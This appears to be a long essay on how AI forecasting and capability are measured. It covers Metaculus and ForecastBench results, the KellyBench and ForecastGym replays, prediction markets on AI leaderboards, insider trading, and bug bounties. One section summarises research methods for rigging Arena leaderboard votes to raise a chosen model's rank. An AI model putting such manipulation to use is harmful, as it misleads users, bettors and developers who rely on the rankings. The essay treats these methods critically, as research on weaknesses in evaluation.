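Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI bots forecast future events. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus built some of the bots, and the makers of the other 111 competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them, although a bot might still have found a related market price elsewhere.

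Each forecast's peer score compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question. For a yes-or-no question, the score takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies the difference by 100. Someone who says 80% when everyone else says 60% gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't. A score of zero is average. A hard question does not by itself lower anyone's peer score, because it lowers everyone's raw score.

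With only two forecasters, a forecaster's peer score is 100 times the log growth in wealth they would get from Kelly betting at the other's probabilities. A head-to-head score of −1.25 therefore corresponds to losing about 1.25% of one's wealth per bet, assuming no fees or spread.

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with professional forecasters on 99 shared questions. It chose the ten bots that had done best on questions the professionals did not answer and, for yes-or-no questions, used the median of their forecasts. Choosing the bots by their success on the shared questions would have made the team look better than it was. The 95% interval for the team's score against the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side.

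In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41 on 93 questions. The improvement of almost 19 points is about four standard errors, too large to explain by luck in the scores, though the questions were different. One close season doesn't prove that the gap has gone, because the professionals also failed to win clearly in the last quarter of 2024 and then won clearly in each of the next two quarters.

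Even 99 questions are too few to detect small gaps reliably. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so a gap had to be at least five points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 65% forecaster in the earlier worked example makes money steadily from a mispriced market with an edge of only 1.6 points on this scale.

The humans did better still when forecasters were scored individually. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in Metaculus's combined ranking by total score. The best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed it by about two. Taking the median of a team's forecasts cancels errors that its members don't share, so it may have helped the bots more than the humans. Expanding the team beyond ten bots didn't help further, because the extra bots were worse.

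### How much of the score belongs to the model

To compare models, Metaculus runs more than 60 bots with the same simple prompt. Each bot receives a summary of recent news, considers how the question might resolve either way, and gives a probability. Such bots took first place in the first quarter of 2025 and second place in the next. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty.

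The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools at once, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, and combined repeated forecasts. It used commercial models that anyone can pay to use. Its average peer score was 18.9. The best of Metaculus's own bots averaged 11.3, but in a separate ranking of only those bots, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Differences between models were harder to see. In that separate ranking, GPT-5.1 came first and GPT-5.2 third, both with extended reasoning, and the much older o3 came fourth, a fraction of a point behind GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1, older still, came seventh with an improved prompt, just ahead of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Most of the error ranges overlap, so these results can't reliably rank the models, but they suggest that a better prompt can improve forecasts about as much as a year of model releases. Astral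 Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites another Metaculus analysis, which estimated that forecasting harnesses were equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models.

A simple prompt can still produce a respectable forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in Metaculus's Summer 2025 Cup. But a single-prompt score is a poor guide to the most a model can do, so a sceptic who quotes only that score would understate the model's ability. A developer would overclaim by presenting a prize-winning bot's score as that of the model inside it.

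Metaculus warns against treating GreeneiBot2's features as the cause of its success. The top ten were also the best of 111 outside entries, so some of their lead over the standard bots was probably luck.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score. Someone who wants to finish first needs an unusually good score, and an average score is no better for them than a terrible one. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat one another have a reason to state overly extreme probabilities.

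Suppose a contest has twenty independent questions, each with a 70% chance of Yes, and winning requires an average Brier score of 0.13 or better. An honest forecaster says 70% every time and reaches that score only if at most two events fail to happen, which has a probability of 3.5%. A forecaster who says 80% every time reaches it with up to three failures, which has a probability of 10.7%. The exaggeration triples the chance of winning, although it worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22.

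The temptation is weaker when a contest has more questions, because luck averages out, and when prizes are spread over many places. It probably had little effect on Metaculus's tournament, which had 297 questions, but it would matter far more in a contest with twenty questions and one prize.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores rather than the average. One bot that answered only 51 questions finished 41st, though its average would have put it in the top five. Ranking by the sum gives bot makers a reason to answer every question, so fewer bots rank high because they were lucky on a few.

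In 2018, Witkowski and colleagues proposed a way to restore honest forecasting. The organiser holds a lottery for one point on each question, and forecasters with better scores have a better chance of winning it. The prize goes to whoever collects the most points. When the questions are independent, entrants have the best chance of winning if they forecast honestly. The lotteries make the result depend more on luck, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find the best forecaster. Hypermind instead divides its prize money in proportion to play-money profits, so a trader gains less by gambling on first place.

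### ForecastBench and the price in the question

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Several systems had matched the superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's earlier central estimate, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, was that this would happen in November 2026.

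The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with its own search process. A test for a difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy or a small gap. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. ForecastBench compares them with AI systems that answered later questions, adjusting for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment also argues, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), that developers now know how the database questions work and can prepare for them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest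 in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Market questions pose a further complication because tournament entrants can see a recent market price with each one. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated the score for submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench's published scale runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, while the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6.

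By this calculation, most of a good score comes from the market price. ForecastBench runs some models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price. About three-quarters of the ranked entries did no better than copying would have.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price the entries were shown, but that price was ten days older and less accurate. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the newer price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass if tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable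 for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included from the start. But Cassi's system attracted attention because it topped the ranking on largely the same data, so its result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

Published scores also change as the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, though they had made their last forecast two years earlier. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market to predict, which changed the scale. If a developer compared an August score with an April one, the difference would partly reflect the change in questions.

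### Replaying a football season

Live questions take weeks or months to settle. A replay is much faster because the tester reveals past events to the model in order. KellyBench replays the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The model receives historical statistics and a place to write code, and it must place at least one bet, however small, on each of about 120 match days.

Bets use real bookmakers' odds with a margin of 5.3%, meaning the prices of a match's possible results add up to 105.3% instead of 100%. A bettor with no skill loses about 5% of every pound staked. Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times.

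| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. Results varied so much between runs of the same model that a single trading account would have revealed little. For example, the best run by Gemini 3.1 Pro beat four of the five by GPT-5.4 or came within a point of the best.

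GPT-5.4's loss was small partly because it bet cautiously. On the bets they placed, both it and Claude were 0.016 behind the market in logarithmic score. A bettor with that deficit who staked the full Kelly amount would lose about 84% over 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average for the season. GPT-5.4 bet far less than that, and in one run it cut its stakes to pennies after concluding that it had no advantage, which is a useful ability but a different one from predicting football.

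Other failures were also unrelated to football. In eight runs the model declared the season finished while matches remained, and one run of Kimi K2.5 ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its money on a single match. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two-thirds of its money here, but it had better Brier scores than Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices in the comparison by Gu and colleagues. Premier League odds are among the hardest prices to beat, which may explain some of the difference, but the results also suggest that a model can forecast well when asked for a probability and still manage a long series of bets badly.

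Grady and colleagues tested whether a better set-up would help Claude. Research papers and a different harness did not help. When they gave it the checklist experts had written for grading strategies, its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Three runs are weak evidence given the spread in the table, but the result is consistent with the Metaculus results, where preparation made a large difference.

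A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% in the same season, from only 39 bets. That is encouraging for the benchmark but weak evidence of skill, because the strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. The paper's figures show that a well-known statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, more than GPT-5.4 or Claude. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method outperformed every AI model.

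All five models date from early 2026, so their losses are a poor guide to how current models would do. If a later model made a profit, it would be hard to tell whether it had predicted the results or recalled them, because the season ended before the models' training data did. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, then that it should rely on its statistical model instead. The instructions forbid betting from memory, and the researchers saw no sign that any model had done so. Remembering the results would probably have helped the models, so their losses still suggest that they bet poorly. Grady and colleagues plan a live version for when models start to do well.

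### Keeping the answer out of a replay

The choice of questions in a replay can reveal the answers even if the model doesn't remember them, as Paleka and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects questions that have already settled, and one asks whether a certain bill will become law by the end of 2027. It can have settled early only if the bill has passed or can no longer pass. If bills are rarely ruled out that early, a model can guess Yes without knowing anything about the bill.

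Web search is a third way for outcomes to leak into a test. Testers often let a model search the web but exclude pages dated after the forecast. Websites update old pages without changing the date, so a preview of a match can later contain the score. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured the effect by recording search results for 60 Kalshi and Polymarket questions while they were still open, then running the same searches again after the outcomes were known. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from each set of results.

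| Search results | Questions whose answer they all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the outcome (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter: Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter: Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter: Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from false alarms by the AI judge and from outcomes that were already clear at the time. The same model appeared almost three times as accurate with results from Exa, one of the search services, as with evidence that didn't leak the outcome. Exa's filter removed every page with too recent a date but let through the 61% of results that had no date. A developer who tested a forecasting system this way could greatly overstate its accuracy without intending to.

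ForecastGym avoids the problem by replaying only what the search services returned at the time. Its first batch has 150 questions, which opened in September 2026, and a total of 131,000 search results, collected from four services at two-day intervals. The replay hides any result that shows the question's own market price, so a model cannot copy that price, as an entrant in ForecastBench can.

All the models forecast less accurately than the market. At the last forecast before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176, and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. Without search results, every one of them scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the outcomes were known, scored 0.208, with no sign that it recalled them. Simulated bets based on the forecasts made no significant profit.

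This appears to conflict with Gu and colleagues' result, in which three models beat the market. But the two studies used different models and questions, and ForecastGym's agent can't choose its own searches. Most of the extra tests used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was chosen for speed and cost. The finding therefore applies to lightweight agents reading a fixed set of evidence, and a system that can keep searching might do better. When Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading the available evidence. The judge had access to the outcomes, which makes it easier to identify which fact would have helped.

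Changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by up to 0.027 when given the same evidence. Each figure depends heavily on one poor performer. The search services were within 0.006 of each other except for Serper, which returns Google's results, and the models were within 0.003 except for Claude Sonnet 5. A poor search service can therefore hurt accuracy more than using the worst of the four models instead of the best, but the data don't establish that the search service generally matters more than the model.

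### What survives without the bets

Each of these designs keeps some of the four features of stakes and drops others.

| Test | Is the answer still unknown? | Do opponents gain from errors? | Who settles the result? | Who pays for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | Yes | Yes, in play money | The exchange | The trader, in standing and small prizes |
| Metaculus | Yes | Yes, through relative scores | Metaculus | The bot's maker, in lost prize money |
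| ForecastBench | Yes | No | The source market or database | Nobody directly |
| KellyBench | No, and models may remember it | No | Past match results | Nobody directly |
| ForecastGym | No, but models released before the batch cannot know it | No | Kalshi or Polymarket | Nobody directly |

A test of how well a model judges probabilities loses little without real money. A tournament has an advantage over a market, because it collects a forecast on every question, including those where a trader would see no reason to bet.

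The lack of opponents is a bigger weakness. A rival on Metaculus benefits from a bot's bad habits but can't seek them out as a trader can. In KellyBench, the odds don't respond to bets, so a strategy that works once will keep working, and a large bet gets the same odds as a small one.

Replaying a market is faster than waiting for a live one. It also lets a tester run many copies of a model through the same events and change one component at a time, which no live market allows. Replay can still be expensive, and Grady and colleagues put the cost of one season with a model like GPT-5.4 at about $2,000. The evidence also has to be recorded before the outcome, and even a well-kept batch stops being a fair test of new models once developers train them on data from after it closed. ForecastGym therefore keeps collecting new batches, so its testers must still wait for events to happen.

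## Bets on AI rankings, releases and test results

AI systems made the predictions in the trading contests and forecasting tournaments, but people also bet on AI systems, for example on which company's model will top a ranking or when a new one will come out. How well the betting prices measure a model's abilities depends on what settles the bet. Scientists had already used markets to check each other's claims, and those bets were settled by a much better method than most bets on AI.

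### Will the finding hold up?

In the 2010s, several teams repeated published experiments in psychology and economics to see whether the findings would replicate (give the same result in a new experiment). According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Robin Hanson was the first to suggest markets on scientific studies, in *Could gambling save science?* Four of the replication projects ran such markets before the results were public. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the data in *Predicting replicability*, covering 103 findings and more than 15,000 forecasts.

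The forecasters were mostly academics. They first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded contracts that paid one token if it did. The organisers gave them the tokens and exchanged their winnings for cash, so the forecasters didn't risk their own money. Hanson's market maker set the prices. In the table, a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

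| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets beat the surveys in two projects and tied in the other two. Overall, they got about seven more findings right, a modest lead that the money may not explain, because traders could also learn from each other's bets. In the first project, predicting that every finding would fail would have been right 62% of the time, more often than the survey. The forecasters were also too optimistic, as the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues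 (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, got about 70% right with a statistical model instead of bettors.

Still, these prices were informative about the claims themselves, because a new experiment settled each contract. The replication teams set the criterion for success in advance, usually used larger samples than the original studies, and asked the original researchers to comment on the design before collecting data. Traders could not easily change the result. An equivalent AI contract might pay out if an outside tester gets within three points of the score a developer has announced, but the popular AI contracts are about other questions.

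### What a "best AI model" contract forecasts

Polymarket regularly offers contracts on which company will have the best AI model on a certain date. Most of them settle on the leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone can type a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

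P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A ten-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer to the runner-up's 51.4% of the time. A contract on a model ranking first pays $1 whether the model leads by ten points or one, and nothing if the model comes a close second.

The winner can depend on details of the rules, such as how a contract defines "best". Arena can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, an option called style control. The September 2025 contract used scores without it, according to Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*, while October's used scores with it, according to Struct's *Will Alibaba have the top AI model on October 31*. In a tie, both contracts awarded the win to the company whose name came first in the alphabet.

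Shortly before the end of June 2026, Anthropic's contract traded at 83 cents, which implied about an 83% chance that Anthropic would lead Arena's table at settlement. The price didn't measure how well the model worked, and a rival's launch the day before settlement could have made the contract worthless without any change to Anthropic's model. Traders also can't correct the leaderboard's faults. A trader who is sure that Arena overrates a model has to bet on that model, because the contract pays on Arena's score, so a more accurate market reflects those faults more closely.

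A Kalshi contract settles on 31 December 2026 using the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. Bettors can't vote on LiveBench, which makes it harder to rig. In late August, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for the Anthropic contract. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic only a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, mainly because they expected new models before the end of the year. A single result in December can't show whose probabilities were better.

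Kalshi's prices can also mislead readers who treat them as probabilities, because the contract lists nine companies and pays nothing on any of them if another company wins. The panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. If that estimate is right, the nine contracts are worth 90.5 cents together, and rescaling their prices to add up to 100% overstates each company's chance by about a tenth. An outside win was plausible, since the fifth-placed model in August came from Abacus.AI, which wasn't on the list.

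### Faults in the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and found that companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The version with the published score may also differ from the one customers get. The Decoder reported that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, did much worse when Meta submitted the standard version.

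To measure how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. With the same margins, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 20 points on average by luck. This advantage should shrink as the published model collects more votes, but a contract settles on a particular day, which may come soon after a launch.

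Developers can also train on Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test resembling Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A trader would be right to bet on a company that trains this way, even if its customers see little improvement.

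Most of the paper's lead authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism but not the statistical objection, because every published score can be too high if every company may publish the best of many. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena also promised to list retired models and to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from mid-2025, which makes outside checks easier.

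### Paying people to rig the vote

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but an attacker can often guess them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple program could use the words in an answer to recognise a chosen model with about 95% accuracy. In a simulation, raising the second-placed model to first took about 700 dishonest votes. Casting them would have required about 45,000 prompts, because the chosen model appeared in only a few of the pairs.

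An attacker trying to promote a model can save effort by also voting on pairs that don't include it. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival in any pair helps the chosen model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank.

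*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reduced vote rigging to a simple rule, which is to vote for the chosen model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. Adding up to 10,000 such votes moved models up by as many as 15 places. The researchers also found that an attacker can cheat without recognising any model, either by writing prompts in a language that the chosen model handles unusually well or by entering copies of a third model that loses to the chosen one but beats its rivals. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes. This gives contracts on first place some protection, though a bettor can wait for a close race.

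These studies all simulated attacks on past votes, without Arena's live defences. The site limits how fast people can vote and looks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests when the first study appeared. The studies show that the scoring method is vulnerable, but not how much effort or money an attack would take today. An attack would be easier for a model's developer than for an outsider. Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on preventing abuse, points out that a company runs its own unreleased model for Arena, so it could send a copy of every answer to its voting accounts and recognise the model with certainty.

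Betting extends the incentive to cheat from developers to people with no connection to any AI company. Suppose a company's contract trades at 20 cents and someone buys 50,000 of them for $10,000. If rigging the vote would raise the company's chance from 20% to 70%, the expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000, so the attack is worth up to $25,000 to the bettor. A purchase that large would push up the price and reduce the profit. But these markets attract substantial sums, with $1.88 million traded on Anthropic's June 2026 contract alone, according to Struct.

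There is no publicly confirmed case of someone rigging Arena to win a bet. In early 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have manipulated it and made at least $10,000. Arena disputed that such an attack would work, and the claim remains unverified. Goedecke argues that Arena might be reluctant to report cheating by developers because it depends on them for early access to models.

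The closest parallel is a Kalshi contract on whether a singer would have a number one song in June 2026. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5% before one of the singer's songs briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 fake streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out, according to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams, and Castle sells bot detection, so it benefits if platforms worry about the threat. Still, as with Polymarket's bitcoin contracts, the false result needed to last only until the contract settled. Arena contracts have the same weakness because they settle on the ranking at noon on a set day.

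### Insiders and release dates

Release dates are easier to exploit, because some employees know them in advance. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length and describes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

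The flags are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove who was trading. Unusual Whales looked at features such as each account's age, history and bet size. Some newcomers who make large bets are just lucky, and the figures don't show how many similar accounts bet on the wrong date and lost. But luck is unlikely to explain why 13 new accounts all made the same correct bet within two days. One person could own all 13 accounts, and that person might not work at OpenAI.

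Other cases have followed the same pattern. The Information reported that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. In 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Those bets were on the year's most popular searches, not AI releases, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026).

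Some people see insiders as a benefit. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If an employee who knows that a launch is two days away buys at 30 cents, the price rises and outsiders learn something true. However, the public would have learned of the launch two days later anyway, and people can't judge what a model can do from its release date.

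Insiders make their profit from other traders, who will protect themselves if they can. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance, and one trader in ten knows whether it will happen while the rest buy and sell at random. If the launch is going ahead, the informed tenth all buy, along with half of the others, so 55% of traders are buyers. If it isn't, only 45% are. Someone selling to one of these traders should put the chance of a launch at 55%, and must charge 55 cents to break even on a contract that pays $1 if it happens. By the same reasoning, someone buying from one of them can pay no more than 45 cents. An outsider who has studied the company and correctly estimates 53% can't trade profitably at either price. Insiders can therefore make the price more accurate just before an announcement while driving away the people whose research would have informed it earlier. They also complicate tests of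 AI forecasters. A model may predict release dates less accurately than the market because some traders already know them.

Betting can also affect how developers behave. An employee who has bet on a release by 13 December has a reason to oppose a delay, even one for safety testing, and an employee who has bet against it has a reason to cause a delay. Someone who knows about a poor test result could profit from keeping it quiet until they have bet.

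Kalshi bans insider trading, and its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose it (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Google case gives this some support, because a member of the public spotted the suspicious bets in Polymarket's open records. But the bets had already been made, and Polymarket doesn't require users to identify themselves.

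### Predicting individual answers

A forecast can reveal more about a model's abilities if it predicts performance on particular tasks. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to 30 November 2026, entrants wrote programs that estimated the probability that a given AI system had answered a given question correctly. The answers had already been recorded but never released, and the questions weren't in the training data the organisers supplied. The organisers treated the same model in two harnesses as two systems. Entrants could not choose which systems to predict, and their programs could not search the web.

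The contest scores each system separately with the Brier score. A program that always says 50% gets 0.25, which is a weak standard for most systems. If a system answers 80% of the questions correctly, always saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A program has to score below 0.16 to show that it can tell which questions that system will get right. If no entry did much better than this, the system's average accuracy would be about the best available prediction of its performance on a new question. Good entries would let customers estimate the system's success rate on their own mix of tasks, which may differ greatly from the benchmark's.

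Entrants compete for a conference presentation and authorship credit on the final paper. The organisers scheduled their analysis to begin on 1 December. An answer counts as correct if the original benchmark's grader accepted it, so a program that predicts well will also predict the grader's mistakes.

Adding stakes may do little to improve AI models' predictions of test results. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 questions correctly. They were right 81.5% of the time when they bet play money and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant across 18 runs. The six models had answered about 73% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right about 73% of the time.

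### If developers had to back their claims

None of these markets and contests requires a developer to pay when its claim is wrong. Hanson's market maker is one way to arrange that. Suppose a developer says it is 95% sure that its agent will complete at least 80% of an outside tester's hidden tasks. It could sponsor a market that opens at 95 cents, with the constant b set to $100,000. If traders think the chance is only 60%, they will push the price down to 60 cents.

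If the agent then falls short, the developer owes the traders $100,000 × ln(0.40/0.05), or about $208,000. If it succeeds, the traders owe the developer $100,000 × ln(0.95/0.60), or about $46,000. If the traders are right about the 60%, the developer's expected loss is about $56,000, which is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 60% and 95%. Its expected loss to them would have been zero if it had opened the market at 60%, so the exaggeration costs it about $56,000 on average. The developer can't avoid this loss by secretly buying the price back up, because it would still owe the first traders and would give them a second chance to profit.

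The developer could lose at most about $300,000 here. A striking claim can bring in far more than that in sales, so b would have to be much larger to deter a big company. A developer could also sponsor markets only on its safest claims and advertise the doubtful ones without a market. An outside body would have to choose the claims and test them, as the replication teams did.

Such a market would also change the argument about insider trading. A developer's staff know best whether a claim is exaggerated, and if they could trade, the price would reflect what they know about the model's abilities, not just its release date. But an employee could also bet against the claim and then sabotage the test to profit.

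## Bug bounties and paid work as measures of capability

Unlike markets on AI claims, which pay people for judging a model, a bug bounty pays for the work itself. The company paying for an AI system's report has no reason to overstate the system's ability, and it has some reason to reject reports because each one it accepts costs money. A paid bounty is therefore strong evidence that the system succeeded once.

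Estimating a capability also requires knowing how often the system failed. Two systems could each earn 100 bounties, but if one made 200 attempts and the other 100,000, the first succeeded half the time and the second once in a thousand tries. The payments also don't show how much people helped, what the search cost or how the searchers chose their targets.

### XBOW's climb up HackerOne

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other organisations and ranks the people who report flaws. In 2025, the security company XBOW entered its AI system, which looks for flaws in web applications. The system reached first place in the United States, and *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

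The ranking depends on points. The table combines the outcomes of about 1,040 reports, as given in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, with the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| Status of the report | XBOW's reports | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | +7 |
| Accepted but not yet resolved | 303 | +7, lost if it closes any other way |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | None yet |
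| Duplicate | 208 | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative only | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender withdraws it |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how large it is by that programme's standards. A report that earns the smallest bounty therefore gains 17 points in total, while one that the owner closes as not applicable loses five. A doubtful report gains points on average if it has more than a 23% chance of earning a bounty (5/22 ≈ 0.23). A search that finds nothing loses no points, because no report goes to HackerOne. XBOW's software can scan thousands of applications at once, so it could outscore a human expert even if each attempt were much less likely to succeed.

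Programme owners had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports they had decided on. Including duplicates, which are mostly real flaws that someone else reported first, raises the share to 72%. That is a good record, but it contradicts XBOW's statement that programme owners had confirmed every submission. Most of the 303 unresolved reports went to disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, and XBOW does not give its earnings.

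XBOW describes the system as needing no human input, but its staff helped to interpret the programmes' rules and reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. They also withdrew most of the reports in the table's last row, which avoids the penalty. Other software picked the targets likely to give the best return. These are sensible business practices, but they mean that the ranking reflects the work of the company and its staff as well as the AI system.

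The company has not published the number of unsuccessful searches or their cost, so nobody can work out a success rate. It also stopped pursuing the ranking soon after reaching the top. The case shows that an AI system could find many real flaws in live software in 2025, including a previously unknown one in a widely used security product. It does not show how often the system would succeed on software that a customer chose.

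### Counting the flaws in advance

Contest organisers can count the flaws a system misses if they know which flaws are there. DARPA, the American defence research agency, planted flaws in open-source programs for its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch these flaws without human help.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA elsewhere gives 86% and 68%, which would fit a total of 63. ARPA-H, a health research agency involved in the contest, gives that number of challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. With either total, a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a customer who bought one system should expect a lower rate.

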